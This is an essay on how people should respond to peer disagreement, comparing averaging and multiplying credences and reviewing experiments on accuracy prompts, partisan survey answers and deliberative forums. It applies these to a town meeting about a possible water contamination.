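Thomas Kelly agrees in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) that splitting the difference is sometimes right. If your thermometer reads 68 degrees and mine, which has been just as reliable, reads 72, neither of us should trust our own more. But people who disagree about a body of evidence usually still have that evidence, and Kelly thinks it should continue to count.

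Suppose that you and I study the same file. You give a hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and I give it 0.8. On the equal weight view we should both move to the average:

(0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.5

Now suppose the file makes the hypothesis unlikely, and you saw this but I misread it. If we average our opinions, we move equally far, although yours was reasonable and mine was not. A stranger who hadn't seen the file and knew only our two numbers could sensibly settle on 0.5. Kelly asks why we should settle on the same number when we can still read the file.

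Kelly adds a case in which the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but one person says 0.7 and the other 0.9. If peers should average their estimates, both would be reasonable to settle on 0.8 simply because they compared answers. Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and a peer's disagreement. He finds it plausible that even someone who judged the evidence correctly should move a little toward the other person's estimate. He also suspects that most people are too confident about politics and philosophy.

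Elga replies that even if you have judged a series of races much better than your friend, comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence that you have. This is the main difficulty in using Kelly's view as advice, since the person who misread the file will also think the evidence is on her side. In *Persistent disagreement*, Catherine Elgin adds that holding firm seems to deprive people of a way to correct their mistakes. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her dissent gives him no reason to re-examine his own.

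Kelly is right about what the evidence supports, and Elga is right about what you can tell when all you have learned is that a peer disagrees. In practice, you can combine their views. When you discover the disagreement, you should become less confident, and then we should reread the file together. If you find that I skipped a page, you can return to your original opinion, because you now have a reason to trust it that does not depend on the disputed judgment.

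### What averaging leaves out

Averaging has another fault, which shows up when people agree. Suppose that two people start with no view either way about whether a bridge is unsafe. Each then finds separate evidence that makes her 80 per cent confident that it is. They meet and compare figures. The average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8, so on that rule neither has learned anything from the other. But each has evidence that the other lacked:

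1. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1.
2. Both started from even odds, so each woman's evidence multiplied the odds by 4.
3. Together, the two independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 16.
4. Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes this multiplying rule as a shortcut for people who cannot work out exactly how much another person's opinion should affect their own. If the two people assign a claim probabilities p and q, the new probability is pq ÷ [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]. The table compares this rule with averaging.

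| First opinion | Second opinion | Average | Multiplying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.998 |

The last row comes from David Christensen's example of two doctors who independently work out the same drug dose, each allowing for her own fallibility. It would be odd for the more confident doctor to become less sure because her colleague agrees with her. The rules give the same result in the first row because the two opinions are exactly opposed. Easwaran and colleagues think philosophers have used such symmetrical cases so often that averaging has come to look better than it is.

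Averaging also makes the order of conversations matter. Someone at 0.3 who averages with a person at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 finishes at 0.6. If she meets them in the reverse order, she finishes at 0.525. With the multiplying rule, she reaches about 0.63 in either order.

The rule of multiplying opinions is dangerous when the evidence is not independent. If Kelly's two blunderers used it, they would go from 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.95 because of one file they had both misread. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own when the opinions are about objective chances. So before anyone in a public debate is reassured by agreement or alarmed by disagreement, she should find out whether the other person knows anything she does not.

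### Whether political opponents are peers

If people had to split the difference with every intelligent opponent, they would have hardly any political convictions left. Elga thinks his view avoids this result, because political opponents rarely regard each other as peers.

He imagines two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get that question wrong too. A multiplication problem is different because Ann can judge Beth's arithmetic by Beth's undisputed record on other problems.

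An obvious objection is that Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way. Each judges the other's answers by her own, as the overconfident race-goer did. The critic says Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one large dispute and ask whether Beth is her peer about that. Elga answers that this question has no definite answer. Once Ann sets aside everything she thinks about souls, rights and the value of life, she has too little of her moral outlook left to judge how good Beth is at ethics. Without that assessment, the equal weight view does not require her to suspend judgment. Elga also insists that people should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that most people should defer to others much more than they do.

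His answer shows that Ann need not split the difference, but it does not entitle her to be confident. If she has no independent way to tell whether she or Beth is the better judge, she has some reason to be cautious. The argument also covers fewer disputes than partisans might hope. Beth's mistakes about souls would be evidence that she is wrong about abortion, but hardly evidence that she is wrong about whether capital punishment deters murder. Ann can judge Beth's reliability on deterrence by how well she handles crime statistics.

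An opponent also does not have to be a peer for his opinion to count. Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, gives the example of someone who is right 90 per cent of the time on some subject and meets an opponent who is right 60 per cent of the time. When they disagree, either the better judge is right and her opponent wrong (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06). The better judge should therefore be about 86 per cent confident that she is right (0.36 ÷ 0.42). She should ignore her opponent only if he does no better than a coin toss.

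A partisan who claims that her opponents do worse than chance should become less confident in her own view when they share it. If both parties think that the airport car park needs expanding, for example, she should become less confident that it does. Few partisans reason like this, which suggests that they do not believe their opponents are so unreliable.

### Whether the same evidence can support different opinions

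If permissivists are right that the same evidence can make more than one opinion reasonable, peers who disagree need not always move towards each other's views. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one with a confidence of 0.7 in a claim and the other slightly less confident. Each recognises that the other's level of confidence is reasonable. Neither seems to have a reason to change their confidence on discovering a difference they had already thought acceptable. Kelly concludes that defenders of the equal weight view need the uniqueness thesis, which holds that for any body of evidence and any claim there is exactly one rational level of confidence.

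That thesis is fairly plausible if the only choices are belief, disbelief and withholding. It is much less plausible for exact probabilities, since it implies that if 0.7 is right, 0.69 is a mistake. Yet the equal weight view needs probabilities, because without them it doesn't determine how an atheist and an agnostic should split the difference.

*Agreeing to disagree politically* defends the much stricter conclusion that people who reason well about probability and are also reasonable in Rawls's sense cannot persistently and predictably disagree about policy in any substantial way. It extends Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities and their current opinions are common knowledge between them. A permissivist can answer that reasonable people may start from different probabilities. In addition, few real disputants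 know each other's opinions as well as the theorem requires.

Permissivism only partly answers van Inwagen's challenge. It can explain how one juror may reasonably be nearly sure of a defendant's guilt while another, on the same evidence, has a lingering doubt. It is less plausible that the same evidence could justify one economist in being 95 per cent sure that a policy will reduce employment and another in being 95 per cent sure that it will not. Even where both opinions are reasonable, a person who recognises this can no longer call her opponent irrational.

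### Opponents who will not look at the other side's evidence

So far the advice has been to become less confident and look again. Alex Worsnip saw a political problem with this, which Joshi develops. Worsnip imagines two groups: the Twisters, who become less confident when they meet disagreement, and the Stickers, who never do. If both vote as they believe, policy will drift towards the Stickers' views, so the Stickers gain from being stubborn.

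Worsnip's solution separates what people believe from their "personal take", which is their judgment of what their evidence supports before they allow for others' disagreement. A Twister whose evidence makes her 80 per cent confident in a policy might drop to 60 per cent after hearing from the Stickers. She should then be 60 per cent confident but vote on her take of 80. Her vote is honest because the take is her own assessment, and combining everyone's separate assessments draws on more information than combining views that people have already adjusted to match one another's.

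Joshi accepts that this works for people who differ in how they respond to evidence, but argues that it fails when they differ in how they gather it. He calls the refusal to look for evidence outside one's own circle "zetetic intransigence", from a Greek word for inquiry. Suppose a town sets its budget for flood defences at the average of what residents ask for. Half of them, the Stickers, read only sources that oppose the spending and ask for nothing. The other half, the Twisters, read only sources that favour it and ask for $10 million. The full evidence supports $5 million, which by luck is what the town spends. Then the Twisters read both sides and change their request to $5 million. The Stickers read nothing new, and the budget falls to $2.5 million.

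The personal take is no help here, because the Twisters' own assessment of the evidence has changed. Joshi sees three options for them and finds fault with each:

- They can stop reading the other side. But this is irrational, and they cannot know that their own sources are good without looking beyond them.
- They can read widely but vote as their old evidence would have recommended. They would then be supporting a policy they think is wrong, perhaps on the basis of what they knew twenty years ago.
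- They can watch how far the Stickers comply and vote strategically to offset it. This is insincere, and it requires them to know what evidence the other side has on each issue, when surveys show that partisans often misjudge even what the other side believes.

People who refuse to inquire may still know something, so the Twisters cannot simply disregard them. In Joshi's example, Smith saw Jones hide the murder weapon in his study, is certain that Jones is guilty, and will not consider any other possibility. A detective should still ask Smith why he is so sure.

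One could also deny that the outcome is unfair, since everybody had one vote. Joshi replies that people do care how voters get their information, or they would not want limits on campaign spending. That is a fair reply, though the Twisters have a stronger complaint about the result than about the procedure. Because they studied the issue, the town now spends too little on flood defences, judged by their own better-informed views.

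Joshi concludes that none of the three options fully satisfies rationality, sincerity and fairness, and that any of them might be the least bad in particular circumstances. Where people negotiate openly, though, the Twisters can do better than he allows by saying that they now think $5 million is right, explaining what changed their minds, and refusing to settle for less. Changing a belief does not commit anyone to meeting an opponent halfway on policy. The Blog of the APA's *Must We Compromise* (2025) argues that democratic reasons to compromise are less universal than many people assume, because some, such as keeping the losers willing to accept defeat, apply only when a concession would have that effect. The Twisters can't take this approach in a secret ballot, so Joshi's problem remains there.

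### Whether doubtful people can take part in politics

In *Striking a Balance*, on the Blog of the APA, Miguel Egler worries that good thinking may require people to suspend their political beliefs, and that this may require them to stay out of political life. He also cites Michael Hannon and Ian Kidd's argument that intellectual humility can lead to apathy. If humble people withdraw, political decisions will be left to the overconfident.

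Egler proposes that citizens see themselves as jointly inquiring into what to do about a common problem. Scientists already balance the search for truth against moral and practical demands. They are not allowed to torture people to learn something, and the urgency of a problem can affect how much evidence they require. Citizens can strike similar balances. The comparison helps people who are willing to inquire together, but it doesn't help them decide what to do about Stickers.

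Low confidence is a weaker reason to withdraw from public debate than it looks. A voter who has to choose between two plans, and thinks a mistake either way would be equally bad, has reason to vote for the one she considers 55 per cent likely to be better. She can also campaign for it, as long as she doesn't tell people that it will certainly work.

She may argue for a plan that she accepts without believing it is best, as a barrister may argue for a client, if she discloses this. Some people think that scientists accept all disputed theories this way, without believing them. Van Inwagen doubts it, and recalls a physicist who told him flatly that superstring theory would come to nothing, while other eminent physicists were just as sure of the opposite. But even if scientists often believe the theories they defend, it does not follow that they have to, and somebody ought to work on the unlikely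 ones too.

Advocates also have a reason to distinguish their own take from their adjusted belief, as another example from Easwaran and colleagues shows. One person has a credence of 0.8 and two others have credences of 0.6, all based on independent evidence. If the first person hears both original opinions, she should move to 0.9. But suppose the other two have already talked, and each now reports an adjusted credence of 0.69. If she treats these reports as independent, she will count their evidence twice and reach 0.95. In a town where everyone has talked to everyone else, the error could be much larger. Speakers can prevent it by saying where their information came from.

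### The resident and the engineer

The resident puts the chance that the water is contaminated at 60 per cent, and the engineer who runs the plant puts it at 10 per cent. If they averaged, both would say 35 per cent. If they started from even odds and have separate evidence, multiplying their odds gives about 14 per cent. This is much closer to the engineer's figure because he is surer of his opinion than she is of hers.

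She may doubt that his opinion deserves so much weight, since he has a job to protect. That is a legitimate reason to discount it because, unlike "He denies the contamination, so he must be part of the cover-up," it does not assume that she is right about the water. She would do better to ask him why he is confident. If he can show her recent results from an outside laboratory, she should move most of the way to his view, but if he has only a general faith in the plant, she need not move far.

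The engineer should also raise his own estimate a little from 10 per cent when he learns of her neighbour's illness, though he may know far more about water than she does. Even at 14 per cent, either of them could argue for a new test without believing it will find anything.

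## Whether epistemic norms change how people argue and share

Philosophers can argue that the resident and the engineer should think before they speak and hear each other out. We need experiments to find out whether people accept such norms and what leads people to follow them.

Experiments provide less evidence about moral duties. If a reminder makes people share less false news, it doesn't follow that sharing false news is wrong. But the results can matter indirectly, because few people think anyone has a duty to do the impossible, and a duty justified by its good consequences is weaker if those consequences don't occur.

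### Whether people think it immoral to believe without evidence

Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016), in *Moralized Rationality*, developed a questionnaire that in effect measures how far people agree with Clifford. Participants rate nine statements, such as "It is immoral to hold irrational beliefs," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A separate six-item scale asks how important being rational is to them personally. The two scales are meant to separate moral disapproval of irrationality from a personal desire to be rational, since someone may care a great deal about keeping her own house tidy without thinking her untidy neighbours are bad people.

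Seven of the eight studies recruited US adults online, and the eighth recruited students and staff at a university. Average scores were 5.6 to 5.8 for personal importance but 3.6 to 3.8 on the moral scale. So the typical participant wanted to be rational but leaned slightly against calling irrationality immoral. If the moral scores followed a bell curve, roughly two in five participants leaned toward Clifford's view. The two attitudes were only weakly related, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.42.

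The moral attitude is fairly stable. When 198 participants answered the questions again two or four months later, their new scores correlated at 0.77 with their old ones. In a study of 184 people, the moral scores were not reliably related to political orientation. High scorers were less likely to believe in things that lack scientific support, such as astrology. They were also more eager to punish people who reasoned badly and more willing to help a charity that fights irrational beliefs.

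Clifford condemned careless belief mainly because it harms other people. Ståhl and colleagues argue that people who moralise rationality object to irrational beliefs because those beliefs lack supporting reasons, whether or not they cause harm. If that is right, many people who agree with Clifford's conclusion hold it for a different reason.

*The amoral atheist?* (2021) found that believers and unbelievers in its samples from the United States and Sweden differed only slightly in how much they treated the use of logic and evidence as a moral issue. The paper notes that earlier research had linked this attitude to weaker religious belief.

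These findings don't show that Clifford was right, because a moral view's popularity doesn't determine whether it is correct. Agreeing with the statements also doesn't show that someone handles evidence well, since a high scorer may be quick to notice irrationality in everyone but herself. The findings are more useful as advice about persuasion. A critic who calls a belief immoral appeals to a standard that perhaps most listeners reject, and Cusimano and Lombrozo found that many people also make exceptions for loyalty. If the critic instead asks whether the belief is well supported, she appeals to something nearly everyone says they care about.

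### Reminding people to think about accuracy

People often say they would share headlines they would call false if asked. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes two explanations. On the inattention account, people forget to consider whether a story is true when they decide whether to share it. On the other account, they know the story is false and share it anyway, perhaps to cause trouble. A reminder about accuracy should help people who forget to consider the truth, but not people who knowingly share false stories.

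Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with a very small intervention in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020). Some participants rated the accuracy of one headline unrelated to the pandemic, then said which of a set of true and false COVID-19 headlines they would share. The gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines was nearly three times as large as in a control group that had not rated a headline first.

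In a 2021 paper, Pennycook and colleagues ran the test on Twitter, sending private messages to more than 5,000 users who had shared links from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as untrustworthy. The messages asked users to judge the accuracy of a non-political headline. Over the next day, the users shared links from somewhat more reliable outlets. This is better evidence than survey answers because the users were sharing real news with real followers. But the researchers scored outlets rather than individual stories, and an unreliable outlet can publish a true story.

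Effects in this research can sound larger or smaller depending on how researchers express them. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022), Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent. Suppose that, without a prompt, people would share 40 of every 100 true headlines and 35 of every 100 false ones. If a prompt cut the false figure by 10 per cent, to 31.5, and left the true figure unchanged, the gap between the two would grow from 5 to 8.5, an increase of 70 per cent.

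1. The gap between true and false is 40 − 35 = 5.
2. A prompt that cuts false sharing by a tenth brings 35 down to 31.5.
3. The gap is now 40 − 31.5 = 8.5, which is 70 per cent larger.

Both figures are accurate, but people would still be willing to share nearly a third of the false headlines.

Other researchers found weaker effects. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 experiment in 2021 and found no effect among their first 701 participants, but a small one after adding 882 more. Some critics also argued that prompts did little or nothing for American conservatives. In 2024 researchers from both sides of that dispute jointly analysed 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. In all 70 of their analyses, the prompts improved conservatives' choices, but in about half, the improvement was reliably larger among liberals. The prompts therefore probably work for both groups, though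 perhaps not equally well.

Inattention also cannot be the whole explanation, because people share some false stories that they have considered and believe. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026) reports that Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had failed to recognise it as false. This is presented as consistent with the inattention account, but it fits ordinary error at least as well, since these readers had just judged whether each claim was true. Reminders to think about accuracy do little for people who have already thought about it and reached the wrong answer.

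The inattention findings bear on whether people have a moral duty to stop and think before sharing, though the success of the prompts alone does not. A person who passes on a false accusation may say she could not have known better. That excuse is weak if she would have spotted the falsehood when asked whether the accusation was true, because she could have asked herself. Asking takes a few seconds, and people who see a false claim are more likely to believe it later. This supports the duty, but gives less support to blaming people who stopped, thought and were fooled.

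### Paying partisans for correct answers

Democrats and Republicans often disagree in surveys about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may hold different beliefs, or they may just be giving the answer that favors their party. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, tried to tell these apart by giving some participants a financial reason to say what they believed. In two experiments, one on a national survey and one online, they offered these participants small payments for correct answers. In the second, they also paid some participants a smaller amount for admitting that they did not know.

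Bullock and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers closed more than half of the gap between the parties on factual questions. When "don't know" also earned money, the gap shrank by about 80 per cent. For example, if 60 per cent of Republicans and 30 per cent of Democrats would ordinarily say that unemployment rose under a Democratic president, the two payments together would reduce that 30-point gap to about 6 points. They conclude that the gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

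The result has other possible explanations. A participant who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures may give the official answer just to collect the money. Payment may also make people think harder and change their minds. And many participants may have had no belief either way until they were asked. They may guess in their party's favour when unpaid, with no intention to lie, and guess more carefully when paid.

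Later studies suggest that whether people believe the false political claims they make depends on the claim. In 2017 Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. About 15 per cent of Trump's voters chose the picture of Trump's crowd, though it was visibly emptier. They probably did not misjudge the photographs. But when Matthew Graham and Omer Yair used several methods, including payments, to test whether Republicans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election really believed it, they found little sign that those Republicans were pretending.

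Lynch (2026), in *Political Narratives and Concrete Democratic Hope*, discusses the philosopher Manuel Almagro's warning against dismissing political talk as cheerleading. Almagro thinks people can be rationally committed to a political story that makes sense of their experience. Lynch agrees that opponents can both be reasonable given what each has seen and heard, but adds that they may still believe false claims without good evidence. Paying people could not reveal this fault, because someone who sincerely believes a falsehood will bet on it.

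A false answer can break different norms depending on whether it is sincere. If a partisan says unemployment rose without believing it, the complaint is about what he said, and Clifford's rule about belief does not apply. If he believes it, he may be sincere and still have neglected the evidence. Critics who treat every false claim as a lie, or every one as a delusion, will often accuse people of the wrong thing.

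The payments for "don't know" answers matter most for a duty to withhold judgment, which would be unreasonable if people could not tell when they were ignorant. Bullock and colleagues found that people often can tell, and that a few cents is enough to get them to say so. At a public meeting, speakers usually have an incentive to hide their ignorance, because admitting it may lose them the argument.

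### A weekend of discussion in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States gathered in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and all but three stayed to the end. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event, called "America in One Room". Participants read briefing papers that advisers with opposing views had checked for balance. In moderated groups of about 13, they agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys without attending.

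Before and after the weekend, everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these the parties were sharply divided, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15 per cent of each party at the opposite extremes. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26. Some of the biggest changes went against the party's usual position:

| Proposal | Party | Support before (%) | Support after (%) |
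|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65 | 34 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79 | 40 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health-insurance law | Republicans | 69 | 48 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82 | 59 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62 | 21 |

The parties did not converge on everything, and the gap between them grew slightly on a "Green New Deal" of large public investments in renewable energy. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans also rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group hardly changed.

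Fishkin and colleagues stress that people who began at the extremes moved towards the other side on all 26 divisive proposals. Some movement in that direction would be expected anyway, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay put or come down, and some people who answer 10 one week will answer 9 the next for no particular reason. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, because its members could drift in the same way, and the extreme participants moved reliably more than their counterparts in that group.

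### What was left a year later

Most of the change in opinion did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen back to 4.01. On the economy, their average moved to the right, from 4.26 to 4.79, then returned to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on opinions seems to have disappeared. The warmer feelings between the parties also faded.

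Yet shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Trump in voting intentions by 28 points among the participants and by only 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this gap to a "civic awakening". Ten months after the event, participants were more likely than the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress and to think their own opinions worth hearing. They also followed the campaign more closely.

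The 28-point lead exaggerates the weekend's effect. The participants were more educated and somewhat more liberal than the control group from the start. Their share of Democrats was also 3 percentage points higher and their share of Republicans 5 points lower, so the Democratic lead among them was already about 8 points larger. That alone could account for about a third of the 24-point difference between the groups. The statistical analysis, which adjusts for such differences, estimates that changes of opinion over the weekend affected voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points.

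Even though its effects fade, the exercise can still show a town what its residents would think after hearing both sides. The town can ask them right after the discussion, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether their views last. But these results suggest that one good conversation is unlikely to make people permanently more open-minded.

### Whether people reason better or only change their minds

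A change of opinion does not show that people have used evidence well. The participants in Dallas might have followed a persuasive expert or tried to please their new friends. Confidential questionnaires reduced the pressure to please, but they could not show why anyone changed their mind.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, tried to measure reasoning separately from opinion. One of their 19 forums was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through an Australian rainforest. Their method has three steps:

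1. Each person sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", for example that erosion from the track is damaging the coral reefs.
2. Each person ranks a few policies, such as closing the road or laying bitumen on it.
3. For every pair of people, the researchers compare how far the two agree about the statements with how far they agree about the policies.

Suppose two jurors agree closely about erosion, tourism and the value of the forest, but one wants to close the road and the other wants to pave it. At least one has probably not connected her reasons with her conclusion. If two others disagree about the reasons and disagree to the same extent about the road, their positions are consistent. A group scores well when, for most pairs, the level of agreement about the reasons matches the level of agreement about the road, so its score can improve without the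 group reaching a consensus.

Scores rose in the vast majority of the forums. They rose most where the organisers began by building the group and getting its members to adopt norms of discussion. This preparation mattered most when the issue was complicated. Without it, a promise that the group's decision would directly affect policy may even have made reasoning on such issues worse.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that norms themselves affect how people argue. But the forums differed in many ways at once, so something else about the well-prepared ones might explain their success. The measure also covers only whether people's reasons fit their conclusions, not whether the reasons are true, so jurors who all believed the same false report about the reefs could get an excellent score.

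A classroom study also suggests that people can learn to listen better without becoming less sure of themselves. *Democracy and Disagreement*, by Lynch, describes a philosophy course on divisive ethical questions in which some students received extra training in open-mindedness and intellectual humility. By the end, these students held their convictions more strongly than before, while the other students' convictions had weakened. But the trained students rated one another as much humbler than the other students rated each other. Lynch calls the results preliminary, and the training itself may have made students more inclined to see their classmates as humble. If the result holds up, such training is good for discussion but falls short of what the equal weight view asks of peers who disagree.

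These findings give some support to the duty to listen, since they suggest that listening can do some good even between committed opponents. But the people in Dallas had moderators, balanced papers and experts to question, all arranged for them by others. Lynch argues that whether a society protects reliable methods in its schools, courts and scientific institutions usually matters more than whether a particular person uses them. He makes an exception for powerful officials, such as a health secretary who rejects the science on vaccines, and thinks they deserve both moral and epistemic blame. That seems a fair division of responsibility, with ordinary citizens expected to listen when given a decent opportunity and those in charge expected to provide it.

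### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that even conspiracy believers respond to counter-evidence. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An AI chatbot then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Most participants still believed the theory to some degree, though about a quarter ended up below the midpoint of the confidence scale.

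In 2025 the same researchers compared versions of the conversation and found that it lost most of its effect when the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting facts. This supports the view that evidence, rather than politeness or attention, persuaded people. The finding also makes it harder for a believer to claim that no argument could have changed her mind.

In a 2026 experiment by Costello and others, a chatbot told to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as one told to argue against the theory lowered it. The participants were unsure about the theory to begin with, so they may have been easier to persuade than committed believers. Still, people who respond to what looks like evidence can also respond to invented evidence. They need to be willing to change their minds, but they also need to ask Clifford's questions about whether a source is honest and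 how it could know.

### How the town might run its meeting

The town could borrow a good deal from these experiments. Before anyone mentions the waterworks, the chair could seat people in small mixed groups and have each group agree on how to conduct its discussion. The resident and the engineer could both check a one-page summary of what the town knows about its water. Each group could then write one question for the manager, which would give the resident a way to pursue her suspicion instead of just announcing it.

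If someone at a meeting still wants to read out a stranger's post, a neighbour could ask whether she thinks it is true, since she may not have asked herself. The chair can make it easier for her to answer "I don't know" by saying it first.
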